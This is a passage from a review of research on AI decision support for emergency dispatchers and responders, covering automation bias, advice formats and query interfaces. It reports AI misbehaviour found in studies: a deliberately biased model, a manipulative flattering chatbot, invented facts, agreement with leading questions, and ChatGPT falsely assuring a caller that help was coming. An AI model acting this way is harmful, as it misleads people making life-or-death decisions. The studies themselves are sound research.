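*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion study from the same research group, suggests that pathologists in a hurry also become less selective about when they follow the software. Without time pressure, they followed it more closely when its estimate was near their own, but time pressure weakened this pattern. The study describes this as a reduction in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view, and suggests that automation bias may have taken its place. Less confirmation bias is not necessarily an improvement here, because a large gap between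 the software's estimate and one's own is a useful warning. Pathologists under time pressure seem to have made less use of it.

### Puzzles with and without a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, so participants could work out the right answer without medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior one that still worked in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the advice at once, others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer, and a control group had no AI.

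The time pressure came from two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13). Participants who had worked with the clocks kept up their fast pace after the clocks disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If dispatchers do the same, they could check less in the quiet hour after a busy one.

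The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the clocks or without them.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with clocks | Accuracy score, without → with clocks | Over-reliance, without → with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | not applicable |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

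The accuracy score gave one point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one that worked. Over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants matched. When the advice came first, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered accuracy by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 without AI. The advice therefore improved accuracy about twice as much under time pressure, even though participants copied more of its mistakes.

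Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first took 25% less time than those who had to answer before seeing it, and they were almost as accurate. That trade-off could suit a service with a long queue and mostly minor cases, but it would be a poor one if the extra mistakes fell on the sickest patients. An average accuracy score does not show whether they did.

The 59% figure probably overstates how often people failed to check. Half of the recommendations it is based on were for medicines that worked, so participants who confirmed this and looked no further counted as over-relying. Others may have reached the same inferior answer on their own, which probably happens more often when people are in a hurry.

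Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other participants did equally well either way, but took longer when they had to answer first. Delaying the advice could therefore help some dispatchers and only slow others down.

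### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between 7% and 59% comes from what the researchers counted. The pathology study's 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the software was right. Swaroop and colleagues got 59% by counting only cases in which the advice was inferior or wrong. Those made up about 40% of the puzzles, so the 59% is equivalent to about 24% of all answers. The pathology study also counted only experts who had been right beforehand.

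*The Perils of Automation Bias*, a newsletter article (Chierici, 2025), gives an even higher figure, stating that people follow AI into errors 30–90% of the time. It cites a 2024 study by Dudek and Schulte as evidence that people copy wrong recommendations at high rates in time-sensitive decisions. Such a wide range is hard to interpret without details of the tasks. A high rate also points to time pressure as the cause only if people with more time copy fewer errors. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions in their flight simulator, even though they could have checked each one at a glance.

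The effect of time pressure on errors also depends on whether people could have checked the advice. In the alien task, everything they needed to spot bad advice was on the screen, so the clocks could discourage a check that would have worked. Pathologists could in principle count the cells, but counting takes so long that they routinely estimate by eye. They would have done little checking even without the countdown, which may be why it didn't change how often automation bias occurred.

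The tightness of a deadline depends on how long the task normally takes. The 10-second limit on a visual estimate may not have been much stricter than the 60-second limit on each alien, because visual estimates are quick anyway and participants who had advice and no clocks spent more than 75 seconds on each alien. The pathologists also worked both with and without the countdown, as the participants in the first puzzle experiment did with their clocks. If the pathologists, like those participants, kept up a fast pace after the time limit was removed, the study would have underestimated the limit's effect.

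Time pressure can also lead to under-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the advice, while shortening the time before their first answer had no consistent effect. Hou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same experiment, that enough time after the advice reduces blind adherence. The first account fits the simple explanation that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, whether that is advice they saw first or a decision they had already made.

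In dispatch, the effect of time pressure may depend on whether the dispatcher has already formed a judgment when the system's advice appears. A cardiac arrest alert that appears halfway through a call may reach a dispatcher who has already decided that the patient has fainted, and a long queue would make the alert easier to dismiss. If a ranking appears before the dispatcher has thought about the patients, it is more likely to go unchallenged. Neither prediction has much direct support yet, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

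None of these experiments used dispatchers, and all of them created time pressure with a clock. In a dispatch centre, the pressure comes from waiting callers and from patients who may be getting worse. The EMERDEC project, described in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, comes closer to real conditions by combining fieldwork with simulated incidents and measuring responders' stress and workload with wearable sensors. A similar simulation for dispatchers could vary the number of waiting calls and record which questions dispatchers drop first.

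## The form in which advice is shown

A dispatcher with a queue of callers may glance at the software's advice for only a second or two, so its wording affects how much the dispatcher learns from it and how easy it is to disagree. Suppose a woman calls a crisis line about her brother, who has schizophrenia and stopped taking his medication two weeks ago. He is shouting at people who aren't there and has thrown a plate, but she doesn't think he would hurt anyone. The dispatcher can send a medical team or the police. The software puts the chance of violence at 30%, and its designers could present the result in any of these forms:

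| Form | What the dispatcher sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Send police." | under 1 second |
| Flag | "Risk of violence." | under 1 second |
| Summary | "Off medication two weeks. Shouting, threw a plate. No threats reported. Weapons: not asked." | 4 seconds |
| Probability | "Chance of violence: 30%." | 1 second |
| Explanation | "Send police, because the caller mentioned shouting and a thrown plate." | 3 seconds |
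| Decide first | "Police or medical team?" and, after the answer, "Send police." | 2 seconds, plus the time to decide |

The times are rough estimates at four words a second and leave out any thinking or checking. The command and the flag both reflect the designers' decision, made in advance, that 30% is high enough to act on.

### Commands and flags from a biased model

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared advice given as commands with advice given as flags. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between medical help and the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied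 whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no AI advice. The rest received suggestions from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One version suggested calling the police equally often for every group. The researchers had trained the other, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest it more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice appeared as either a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

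The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to the other, where 1 means equal treatment.

| | No AI | Biased model, command | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

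Only the four figures for commands differ significantly from 1. If participants sent the police to 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinicians were about as susceptible as the other participants.

The flags seem to have protected people mainly because people ignored them. A command to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.7 to 3.8, depending on the group and the model. The biased model's flags had no measurable effect, but among non-experts neither did the unbiased model's (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.73). Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags (odds ratio 1.57) but not to the biased model's (0.87), which may mean they could tell good advice from bad. However, the difference between those two odds ratios is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) by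 the usual test, applied to the published confidence intervals.

In the same test, the evidence that flags work better than commands is stronger for religion than for race. With the biased model, flags produced significantly less disparity than commands between Muslim and other men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American and white men, the difference between flags and commands could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts).

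The forms also differed in how often they appeared. A command appeared on every call, including commands to send medical help, while the flag group saw a message only when the model classified the call as potentially violent. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating race and religion outright may not have triggered participants' own prejudices, so the equal treatment without AI may be misleading too. The study measured disparities and did not score answers as right or wrong, so it cannot show how much harm ignoring a good model's flags would do. It is an early result from a 2021 online experiment, and later tests of less direct advice have been less encouraging.

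### Less direct advice in intensive care

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) expected softer advice to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. They gave 228 US critical care physicians complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The software showed each group either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their top rating.

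| Form of advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor because the model did worst on complex cases, yet physicians who saw the advice in its most direct form made the best decisions. They did significantly better than those who were shown options to avoid (p = 0.002), but their lead over physicians without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

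Part of the explanation is that the physicians adjusted the advice. Many kept one half of a poor recommendation, such as the amount of fluid, and changed the other half by one step. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. They also copied some poor advice outright. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who could not see it. The increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good.

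A list of treatments to avoid could also mislead physicians. When the software warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many of the physicians shown these lists said they would rather see what to do. Some of those shown several options to consider found them confusing, and one disliked getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

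These physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, so a wrong recommendation could still be close to the right one. The hotline experiment had only two choices, so a wrong command was the opposite of the right one. A real dispatcher who reads "Send police" might send a medical team and ask the police to wait around the corner. If the service allows that, a mistaken command does less damage than the hotline results suggest.

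### A summary with and without a recommendation

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a summary display, with and without recommendations, on 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers who treat severe injuries. Participants heard recorded reports on 12 injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, after which participants had 30 seconds on a clock. In three cases they had no support. In another three, the display summarised the findings as the recording played and marked abnormal values. In the other six, the same display added a recommendation and a risk estimate for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

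The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as without support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the study does not show that adding a recommendation works better than showing the summary alone.

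The timing of the answers suggests that the recommendations contributed even less. In 134 of the 408 decisions in the condition with recommendations, participants moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Among answers that participants settled on while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the condition with recommendations and 55% in the condition with only the summary, even though the two screens were identical up to that point. Participants changed only 16 wrong answers to right ones after a recommendation appeared, so later switching explains little of the gap. Chance may account for much of the gap, or participants may have listened more closely when they knew that the software would soon give its own answer.

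Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Only two people switched to a wrong answer after seeing it recommended, probably because most had already decided. Neither display measurably changed the time to the first or final answer, although the clock could not have shown a delay of more than 30 seconds.

Participants preferred the summary with a recommendation to no support, but they disagreed about the recommendation's value. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician found a contrary recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it prompted a second look. A surgeon found being contradicted "discomfiting". Participants also worried that overruling a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency.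 The experiment tested people alone, so it can't show how a trauma team would discuss a recommendation that everyone can see.

A summary caused less worry, which may be a weakness. It also reflects choices about what to include, though one participant called it "pretty objective". If the software lists the shouting and the thrown plate but omits the sister's view that her brother is harmless, the summary supports sending the police without recommending it. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing which information is missing. In the example call, "Weapons: not asked" may be the most useful part of the summary, because the dispatcher can still ask.

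### Probabilities and confidence displays

Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about what such a display should show. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment and 15 wanted a probability. Some of the physicians they then interviewed found risk levels hard to act on, and one asked of a medium risk, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

The answer to that question depends on the harm from each mistake as well as the probability, as it did with the cardiac arrest alerts. In the example call, suppose the police would prevent three times as much harm if the man is violent as they would cause if he is peaceful. The threshold for sending them is then 25%, so a 30% chance of violence favours the police. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the same 30% favours the medical team. A command or a flag hides this judgment from the dispatcher. One surgeon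 in the trauma study objected to recommendations for a similar reason, saying that many such decisions "are based on values and not data". A service could set the threshold openly and show it beside the probability, which would add a second or so of reading.

Showing a number does not ensure that people weigh it well. Misleading percentages still swayed the nurses and nursing students at Ohio State. The Swedish dispatchers followed the ambulance tool's high-confidence and low-confidence marks about equally often. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people who saw a risk prediction at the start moved further from incorrect predictions when they had more time. A dispatcher can read a percentage in a second but needs longer to work out why it might be wrong. The percentage is also useful only if it is calibrated, and none of the dispatch studies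 in Lee and colleagues' review had checked this.

Telling people beforehand how often the system errs may be easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI. The warnings reduced how much of the bias participants took on. A warning before a shift would add no time to a call, though its effect could fade if the shift is long.

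### Explanations

Designers often explain a recommendation so that people can judge it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and may even increase it, because people seldom study each one and instead develop a general sense of when to trust the system. The evidence since then is mixed, probably in part because some explanations make the advice easier to check while others only make it sound better.

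*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, from 2025, found that explanations helped in two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions the most, but partial ones, which left people to complete the reasoning, still did better than none. In tasks like these, a person who understands the explanation can often confirm the answer immediately.

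The explanation in the example call offers no such proof. The dispatcher already knows about the shouting and the plate, and neither settles whether the man is dangerous. An explanation that accurately described how the model reached its result would help more if it exposed a bad reason, such as the man's religion. Language models, however, write fluent reasons even for wrong answers. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give such models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate the answers are.

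Reading the explanation takes about three seconds. To check it, the dispatcher has to ask the caller another question, which takes perhaps ten seconds more. Dispatchers who read the explanation but skip that question may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Decide-first displays are a form of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that make people think before they can use the advice. Other forms impose a wait or ask for a written reason. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these designs also reduced reliance on correct advice. As with the flags in the hotline experiment, people may have followed less of the advice, whether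 it was right or wrong.

In the 2021 experiment, the designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that such people also gain more from explanations shown without a recommendation. If a dispatch centre installs one design for everyone, the staff who most need help may therefore benefit least.

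A randomised trial found no overall benefit from having physicians decide before they saw an AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who first wrote down their own scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both scores were higher than the 75% that physicians had scored before seeing any AI advice. The group that saw the advice first did 8.9% better (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer most like a dispatch decision.

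Physicians in the trial's decide-first group pasted their answers into the chatbot together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards what the physician had written. Agreement from such a system is weak evidence that the physician is right, so a decide-first system should generate its advice before it receives the dispatcher's answer.

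Two tests from 2026 involved AI that pushed people in a particular direction. Vejandla and colleagues returned to biased advice in mental health emergencies and found that forcing designs did not reduce the bias in people's decisions, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques such as flattery. A brief warning at the right moment cut the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the result did not differ measurably from having no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that more effort means more protection.

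How much time deciding first adds depends on the task. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who decided first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the advice first took 631, a difference of 57 seconds that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles under time pressure, the difference was 14 seconds. On the example call, the dispatcher has probably formed a view by the time the sister has described the situation, and recording it would take one keystroke. The trauma participants had often chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared, so showing advice late can have much of the same effect as a decide-first design. But the advice may then come too late to influence the decision, as it did in a third of the trauma cases.

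### Matching the form to the model and the task

The case for commands is that people act on them, and the case for flags is that people find them easier to ignore. Which is better depends on who is right when the dispatcher and the software disagree, because advice changes nothing when they agree. With two options, the effect of the advice is:

extra correct decisions = disagreements × share in which the dispatcher gives way × (share in which the software is right − share in which the dispatcher is right)

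Suppose dispatchers and a biased model disagree on 100 calls, 80 about white men and 20 about Black men. The model is right in 70% of the disagreements about white men but only 30% of those about Black men. Dispatchers defer to the model half the time when its advice is shown as a command, and one time in ten when it is shown as a flag.

| | Command | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Calls about white men | 16 more correct | 3.2 more correct |
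| Calls about Black men | 4 fewer correct | 0.8 fewer correct |
| All calls | 12 more correct | 2.4 more correct |

A manager who looked only at the total would choose the command, although it makes decisions worse for one in five callers' relatives, all of them in the same group. No choice of wording fixes this, because the flag reduces the harm to Black men but gives up most of the benefit to everyone else. Correcting or withdrawing the model for the affected calls would avoid this trade-off.

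Before it chooses a persuasive form, a centre therefore needs to know how often the software is right when it disagrees with dispatchers, separately for each group of patients. It can find out by running the software without showing dispatchers the output, then comparing that output with their decisions and the later outcomes. The hospital or ambulance record usually shows which was right about a cardiac arrest, but the answer may never become clear for the man in the kitchen, since a peaceful police visit doesn't prove that a medical team would have been safe alone. When a centre cannot measure the model's errors, it is safer to start with a summary that includes the missing facts than with a command.

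The form of the advice should also depend on what evidence the dispatcher has. When the Swedish ambulance tool and the dispatchers disagreed, the tool's assessment was usually better, which favours a direct recommendation. On the crisis line, the dispatcher can hear how frightened the sister sounds and ask what is happening now. If the software works only from a transcript, a form that leaves the decision open makes better use of what the dispatcher knows.

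Urgency favours short advice, but a short command does not have to state the final decision. A dispatcher can read "Ask about weapons" in under a second and carry it out in perhaps ten. If the model is wrong, the dispatcher has asked one unnecessary question. A biased model could still lead dispatchers to question some families more than others, but that does much less harm than sending armed officers to a man who needs his medication.

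## Interfaces that let responders question the system

A *query interface* is a screen or voice channel through which a person can ask the system for its reasons, its sources or further facts. It differs from a prompt such as "Ask about weapons", which sends the dispatcher back to the caller for more information.

Most of the tools described so far push information, whether or not anyone wants it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes another such tool, an assistant called Cora at a 911 centre in Washington state. Cora follows emergency calls and adds checkmarks to the dispatcher's screen to confirm which details the dispatcher has collected.

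A query interface shows information only when someone asks for it, so it doesn't interrupt a busy call, but it helps only people who already suspect that something is missing. A dispatcher who hears "sort of snoring" and assumes the patient is asleep has no reason to ask about it, so a query interface can't replace a cardiac arrest alert. It could be more useful to a dispatcher who has seen an alert and doubts it.

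### One question from start to finish

Suppose a river has flooded and a caller reports a man stuck in a car on the far bank. The dispatcher asks an assistant built on a language model whether a fire engine can still cross the bridge on Mill Lane.

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The dispatcher asks aloud what is known about the Mill Lane bridge. | Speech recognition turns "Mill Lane" into "Hill Lane". |
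| Retrieval | The software searches today's call transcripts, the road map and the flood protocol. | The map dates from 6 a.m., before the water rose. |
| Answer | The screen shows "Open, 18-tonne limit" and a link to the map. | The weight limit is in none of the sources. The model invented it. |
| Check | The dispatcher opens the map and looks at its date. | The dispatcher sees that there is a link and doesn't open it. |
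| Follow-up | The dispatcher asks which callers have mentioned the bridge since noon, then tells the crew which road to take. | The dispatcher asks "It's still open, isn't it?" and the model agrees. |

If speech recognition, retrieval and the written answer are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole answer is right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). The dispatcher can easily spot a misheard name if the screen repeats the question, and an old map if the answer includes the map's date. The invented weight limit is harder to catch, because the dispatcher has to notice that the source doesn't contain it.

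The wording of the question also matters. In *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of language models on wildfire tasks, rewriting tool-use tasks in plain words lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 0.175 and Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.126. An incident commander at a fire will probably not use a test-writer's wording either.

There are reasons to expect that an AI assistant will sometimes wrongly answer yes to a responder's leading question, though how often is unknown. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists agreeableness among the features of language-model assistants that could lead to misplaced trust. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the chatbot's analysis leaned towards what the physician had already written. Responders can be taught to ask neutral questions instead, which take no longer to ask.

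### What written scenarios and simulated calls can show

The easiest way to test an assistant is to give a model and a group of experts the same written scenarios and count how often they agree, as the comparison of GPT-4o Mini with paramedics did. The results are evidence of how a model answers a complete, typed question. The test doesn't include getting the facts from a frightened caller or deciding whether to believe the model's answer.

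*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency calls by using GPT-4o to play both the caller and the dispatcher in 100 invented emergencies based on 50 hospital records. Before each dispatcher turn, the software updates a summary of the call, assigns the call to one of 32 complaints and retrieves the instructions for that complaint. It then produces a single question or instruction. If the caller has given too little information to identify a complaint, the software uses the category "Lack of Information". An assistant for human dispatchers could retrieve protocols in the same way.

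Four physicians rated the dialogues and found that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of them and gave the caller advice in 91%. This suggests that the software can produce a plausible call when the caller is also software. The ratings don't show that real callers would follow the advice, or that dispatchers would make better decisions with such an assistant. Every caller gave the same address, 123 Main Street, which removed a common source of delay in real calls. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the model invented facts, and they estimated response times, such as 1.8 seconds per turn in life-threatening cases, from the number of utterances.

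The simulation is more useful for comparing ways of asking questions. Dialogues with one question per turn were rated higher than those with several. Li and colleagues also found failures in which the software asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early. A centre could use such results to choose which designs to try with its staff. *VicSim* (2025), which simulates victims for dispatcher training, is at the same stage, since its developers have not tested it in training with dispatchers.

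The most useful evidence would come from the performance of real responders, but there is very little of it. There appears to be no published trial in which working dispatchers or incident commanders question a language model during live incidents. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a tool that 911 centres use in training, which compares what the call-taker did with the centre's manual after the call has ended. It had helped to review 1,701 real calls, saving about 11 minutes on each. This is evidence that the tool is used in practice, but not that it improves decisions during a call.

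### When the software talks to the caller

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) tested a talking assistant on 25 university students and staff without first aid training, who had to act on what it told them. Each participant entered a cubicle and found a mannequin with fake blood pumping from a deep shoulder wound. ChatGPT played the 911 call-taker, with instructions to keep replies under 30 words and always ask a follow-up question.

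Only five of the 25 participants controlled the bleeding. ChatGPT told nearly all of them to press on the wound, but told only 72% to keep pressing. It also suggested that 52% move the victim or a limb, which can cause harm in some situations. Participants who failed trusted it about as much as those who succeeded (18.6 and 18.0 on a scale from 5 to 25). Participants could question it at any time, but only 11% of their turns contained a question, and they never gave it an instruction.

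One published transcript contains several errors that a query interface would have to guard against. ChatGPT asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing, and the participant answered no. That could mean the victim was unconscious, not breathing or both, and a victim who isn't breathing may need chest compressions. ChatGPT did not ask which, and moved on to the wound. Later it assured the participant that emergency services were on the way, although it had not asked for an address and could not send anyone. The participant said afterwards that ChatGPT "gave good advice", but that they would have liked more guidance.

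The experiment had no group that worked alone or with a human call-taker, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or did harm. The sessions took place in early 2024, and current models would probably give more consistent instructions. But people without first aid training would still have trouble recognising wrong instructions. Trained responders are better able to spot them, but whether they would ask more questions is untested.

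This experiment did not test a handover, because participants had no human to turn to. Snohomish County uses handovers on its non-emergency line, where an assistant called Ava has processed more than 200,000 calls since late 2024. FOX 13 Seattle reports that the line received about 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours of a severe storm. Ava transferred 149 of them, about 6%, to human dispatchers as possible emergencies. One was from a woman whose husband had a health condition and was stuck in a chair lift between floors.

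These are real calls, but the figures don't show how many of the 149 were urgent or how many urgent calls Ava failed to transfer. To find the missed ones, someone would have to review a large sample of the calls that stayed with the software. If one in 200 of the remaining 2,350 calls was urgent, Ava would have missed about 12. A reviewer who checked 100 of them at random would have a 60% chance of finding none, and would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

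The handover can also pass on errors, because a dispatcher who receives a transferred call with a summary may take the summary as fact. The dispatcher could instead start afresh, as ambulance crews do, and ask the caller again what the address is and whether the patient is breathing, which takes only a few seconds.

### Asking a drone why it acted

Search-and-rescue drones need a way to show the reasons for their actions, because one operator may supervise several that change course without approval. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) describes drones that report their current strategy and permissions on request. If a drone slows down and descends because of poor visibility, for instance, the operator needs to know the reason. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) considers what the operator might then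 change, such as the confidence level a drone must reach before it follows a possible victim, or whether it needs permission to do so.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) chose to give operators explanations without waiting to be asked, because a flight leaves little time for questions. They showed 90-second recordings of drone missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the workers understood both events with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. With only about 16 workers per recording, that difference could easily be due to chance.

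In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed the drone had found a person, although its video was on the screen. When a single drone reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers looked at its video or wanted to. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% looked at both videos. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but they did not test a version without explanations. The results fit a simpler account, that people ran out of time to check.

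Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested a fuller exchange between operator and system. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, directed three simulated drones over a disaster zone. The operator states a goal by voice or marks it on an image, and a language model writes a plan. The operator sees a summary and can open the model's reasoning and code. The operator then approves the plan or rejects it with a comment such as "Avoid the northwest quadrant". Each operator completed ten missions with each of four methods.

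| Method | Successful missions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the control code by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Basic language model without rescue knowledge | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Full system, first plan carried out without review | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full system, operator reviews the plan | 94% | 463 seconds |

Review added 76 seconds per mission and made 32 more missions in every 100 succeed, so each additional success took about four minutes of extra time. This may overstate the extra time, because timing stopped when a mission failed, and failures were more common without review.

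Half of the failures without review happened because a drone flew into a wind zone that appeared after the mission began. The model's information was out of date, like the map of the flooded bridge, and operators could correct it because they had received a weather alert. The result supports human review when the person has newer information than the software. It does not show that asking for reasons helped, because operators in the same condition could also reject the plan.

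The comparison with manual control is weaker. Rescue crews do not normally fly drones by writing Python code, and the difference between 94% and 87% could be due to chance (two-proportion test, p ≈ 0.09). *Chat with UAV* (2025) also compared drone control through a language model with a conventional ground station. Its 60 participants had experience with drones or robots, but they judged recorded clips, so the study measured their preferences, not how well they could fly.

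Asking the system questions also takes the operator's eyes off the scene. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the gaze of 13 people from a US university as they played a search-and-rescue game. In two of three rounds, they could press a key for directions from a language model. With this help, they scored higher and rescued more victims per step, but did not save significantly more victims in total. They also looked at the game less and at the chat more. Those who had done better on attention tests, whom the study calls experts, kept more of their attention on the game.

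Players could request guidance but not choose the question. Each request also revealed the victims' otherwise hidden health for five seconds, so the higher scores may have come from that information rather than the language model's advice. The researchers left tests of incorrect guidance for a later study. Those would be harder, because players looking at the chat may miss the evidence that the advice is wrong.

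### Dialogue compared with a one-way display

According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), earlier research shows that dialogue can help people rely on AI more appropriately than static explanations do, but can also increase over-reliance when the AI is wrong. Two recent experiments show how both effects can happen.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others could explore the reasons for it on a dashboard, through a chat with preset questions, or in free conversation with a language model.

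| | Accuracy | Average time for the whole study | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 22 minutes | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 34 minutes | 29% |
| Chat with preset questions | 67% | 52 minutes | 23% |
| Free conversation | 63% | 62 minutes | 11% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in over-reliance from the dashboard to free conversation was statistically significant. People in the free conversation group also understood less well which facts drove the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suggest that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which fluent answers strengthened. However, the free conversation group did not report more trust than the dashboard group, so a centre that only surveyed its staff about trust could miss the over-reliance.

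Free conversation took 28 minutes longer than the dashboard, or nearly three minutes per loan. Dispatchers in Copenhagen needed less time than that, an average of 1.7 minutes, to recognise a cardiac arrest. The experiment required participants to look at at least two explanations in each conversation, so a dispatcher with one short question would need less time. But the extra time did not measurably improve accuracy, even though no patient was waiting.

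The experiments by Jones and colleagues are more favourable to dialogue. In one, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then either discussed five of the questions with a language model or saw a one-line hint with its answer. For the last question, the researchers chose one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. The AI changed the student's mind in 42% of cases through conversation but in only 17% through hints.

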